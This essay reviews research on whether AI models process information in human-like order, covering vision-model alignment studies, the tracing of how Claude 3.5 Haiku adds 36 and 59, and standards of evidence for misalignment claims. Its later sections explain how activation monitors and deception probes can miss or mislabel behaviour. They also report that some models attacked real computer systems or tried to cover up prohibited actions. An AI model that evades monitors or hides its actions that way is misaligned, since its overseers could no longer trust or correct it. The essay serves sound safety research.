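Sucholutsky and Griffiths derived a prediction about generalisation from information theory. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to a dog than to a fish?" Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of such questions on which the two would disagree. The number of answers the student needs is then proportional to at least

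$$\frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The value is 1 if they never disagree, 1.9 if they disagree on 10% of questions, and 34 if they disagree on 40%. At 50%, the answers carry no information. At 90%, the value is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can correct for it. Models that are very human-like or very un-human-like should therefore learn well from a few examples, and those in between should do worse.

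Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people, and found the predicted U-shape. They also tested robustness with ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that most image classifiers get wrong. By one of their three measures of human-likeness, the five most human-like models classified 60% of these photographs correctly, the five closest to the average classified 10% correctly, and the five least human-like classified 31% correctly.

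Groups of five can differ in many other ways, including overall ability. After controlling for each model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, the researchers found correlations of 0.11 to 0.24 across three robustness tests, so human-likeness accounted for at most about 6% of the remaining variation. These correlations used the squared distance from average human-likeness, so a very un-human-like model counted the same as a very human-like one. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-likeness is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The BEiT family of models had very low human-likeness but learned well from few examples.

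Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, provided stronger evidence by changing the representations and measuring the effect:

1. They took a large vision model and adjusted its representations to fit people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.
2. They used this "teacher" to label a much larger set of image triplets as people probably would.
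3. They fine-tuned other vision models on those labels.

Fine-tuning raised the models' agreement with people from 36–57% to 66–69% on triplets from broadly different categories, where guessing would give 33%. The fine-tuned models also did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning from a single labelled example per category, and their accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that making representations more human-like can improve generalisation. Some of the gain may have come from the teacher's other knowledge, since Sucholutsky and Griffiths had noticed that training a model to imitate another tends to increase both human-likeness and learning from few examples. However, when a fine-tuned model and an unaligned comparison model differed, every participant in a follow-up study agreed more with the fine-tuned one, so the models had learned something specifically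 human.

Both studies compared which images a network and people treat as similar, but neither measured processing order. Muttenthaler and colleagues came closest to timing when they compared the models' uncertainty with people's response times. For triplets from broadly different categories, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. This shows that the same triplets tended to be hard for models and people, but it doesn't show that they went through the same steps.

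Robustness is also only one part of safety. Mineault and colleagues distinguish it from specification (getting a system to do what people intend) and assurance (being able to check that it does). A drone that recognises people reliably in fog is more robust, even if it follows the wrong person. In the preprint of their study, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) warn that matching people perfectly may not always be desirable, because human judgement contains flaws and contradictions.

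Mineault and colleagues list eight ways in which neuroscience might help with safety, and none of them aims for a matching processing order. They suggest, for example, fine-tuning models on brain data to improve robustness and specification. They also propose inferring the brain's loss and reward functions, which describe what the brain minimises or seeks as it learns. That would bear on values much more directly than processing order does.

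They also offer an argument that does not depend on values. People have long experience with human minds, so a system with a familiar kind of intelligence might be easier to predict and supervise. A shared order could help with this if the model really follows it. If people only assume that it does, their experience of other people could mislead them.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, computes 36 + 59. They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's activity with 30 million "features" and traced which ones influenced the answer. Features are units that often respond to a single recognisable concept.

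The researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 fed into a feature for adding a 6 and a 9, which fed into one for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

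The researchers then asked Claude how it had found the answer. Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. When the researchers traced the sum within this longer conversation, they found the same parallel features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process. If so, it would probably give the schoolbook explanation whichever method it used, so the explanation is almost no evidence about the method.

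In schoolbook addition, you must add the ones before the tens, because the tens depend on the carried digit. In Claude, the two paths run in parallel. A researcher who trained probes on every layer might still find that the last digit becomes readable before the full sum. If she expected the schoolbook order, she would count this as a match, even though the model never carries a digit.

A monitor that checked Claude's arithmetic by looking for the carried digit would either find nothing or detect some other activity that happens to go with carrying, such as the feature for adding a 6 and a 9. If a person answered 85 instead of 95, they probably forgot to carry the 1. Claude could give the same answer because its rough estimate was too low. With an estimate of 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 is 85. An engineer could not fix this error by repairing the carrying step, because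 Claude doesn't have one.

Developers might build a similar monitor for misconduct on the assumption that a model recognises an action as harmful before deciding whether to take it. The monitor would check the middle layers for signs of recognition and raise no alarm if it found none. If the model could choose a harmful action without first recognising it as harmful, the monitor would miss it. This example is hypothetical, but the addition result shows that a model can do a familiar task correctly while skipping the step that people would expect.

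Claude sometimes takes steps that look human. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. In a medical case, its features for a patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that the prompt never named. Claude then suggested asking about vision problems, a sign of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, it instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which pointed to a different diagnosis.

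In the Dallas case, however, there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path through Texas, so a monitor that checked only for Texas would detect only part of how Claude reached its answer.

The researchers also intervened on the feature for adding a 6 and a 9. This feature was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose numbering implies a starting point of 1959. Replacing it with the feature for adding two 9s changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore affects sums in Claude itself, at least in that context.

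Lindsey and colleagues caution that their graphs describe the replacement model and simplify it heavily. They gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. We therefore cannot infer from the addition case how often models depart from human steps. The case does show that models depart from them in simple tasks and that a model's own explanation can fail to reveal this.

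### Three levels of evidence

Claims that a model deceives, schemes or tries to preserve itself also describe it in human terms. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, that such claims often go beyond the evidence. They distinguish three levels of evidence by what each allows a researcher to claim. The last column applies these levels to the claim that a model registers harm before it judges intent, as people do.

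| Level | What the evidence establishes | What the claim about harm and intent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the model does in a stated setting, and how often | The model's blame ratings vary with harm and intent as people's do |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a safety-relevant effect in realistic use | Models that rate blame this way give users better or worse advice across many kinds of case |
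| Causal-mechanistic | Why the behaviour occurs | Changing the early steps changes the ratings as predicted, and rival explanations fail |

A matching order alone reaches none of these levels. It describes internal activity, so it is not evidence of behaviour, and without an intervention it cannot show why the model behaves as it does. None of the layer-time studies tested whether models with a more human-like order were safer to use. The interventions in the harm-and-intent design could provide causal evidence, but only about how the model rates blame in short stories.

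Gupta and colleagues do not treat the levels as successive steps, since a researcher can have causal evidence for a narrow mechanism without showing that it matters in practice. They ask authors to declare their target level in advance, say what evidence would falsify a proposed mechanism, and test plausible rival explanations before attributing a result to it. For a shared order, the rival explanations include the order of the text and the demands of the task.

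Their own experiments show why testing rival explanations matters. They applied existing deception probes to honest responses, such as obvious sarcasm or translations of a deceptive line that someone else had written. The probes often labelled these responses as deceptive, apparently because they had learned to detect the topics and wording that accompany deception. A probe for "recognising harm" could likewise respond to violent words.

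In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues scored the same model responses with different automated judges and scoring rules, and the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and their judge still rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A study that reports a rate of 6% after more worrying training therefore needs a baseline like this one.

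Waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, as it was when governments delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or further investigation. They consider functional evidence a better basis for restricting deployment, and causal evidence appropriate for a safety case that must hold when conditions change.

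A claim that a model is safe because it processes information as people do belongs in that last group. Unlike most claims about deception, it is also reassuring. A mistaken warning may lead a developer to waste time on an investigation or delay a useful product, but a mistaken reassurance may lead her to remove a safeguard. Precaution is therefore a reason to require more evidence for a reassuring claim about shared order.

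### How far developers rely on internal activity

Developers now have practical reasons to read a model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from the long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

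Written reasoning may become a less useful guide to what a model is doing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up prohibited actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted.

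Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

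This work can be done even if the model doesn't process information in a human order. A monitor meant to stop a harmful action needs a signal that appears before the action, so its designers need to know the model's own order. Theories of human psychology can suggest where to look first, as appraisal theory did for emotions, but researchers have to confirm the location by intervening on the model.

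Tools that translate a model's activity into ordinary language make it especially easy to assume that the model follows human steps. Ordinary language has words for carrying a digit or weighing an intention, but few for combining a rough size with a last digit. A translation could therefore describe a human method that the model did not use, as Claude's own explanation did. To check for this, researchers could trace by other means how a model adds 36 and 59, then run the tool on the same sum and see whether the text mentions a carried 1.
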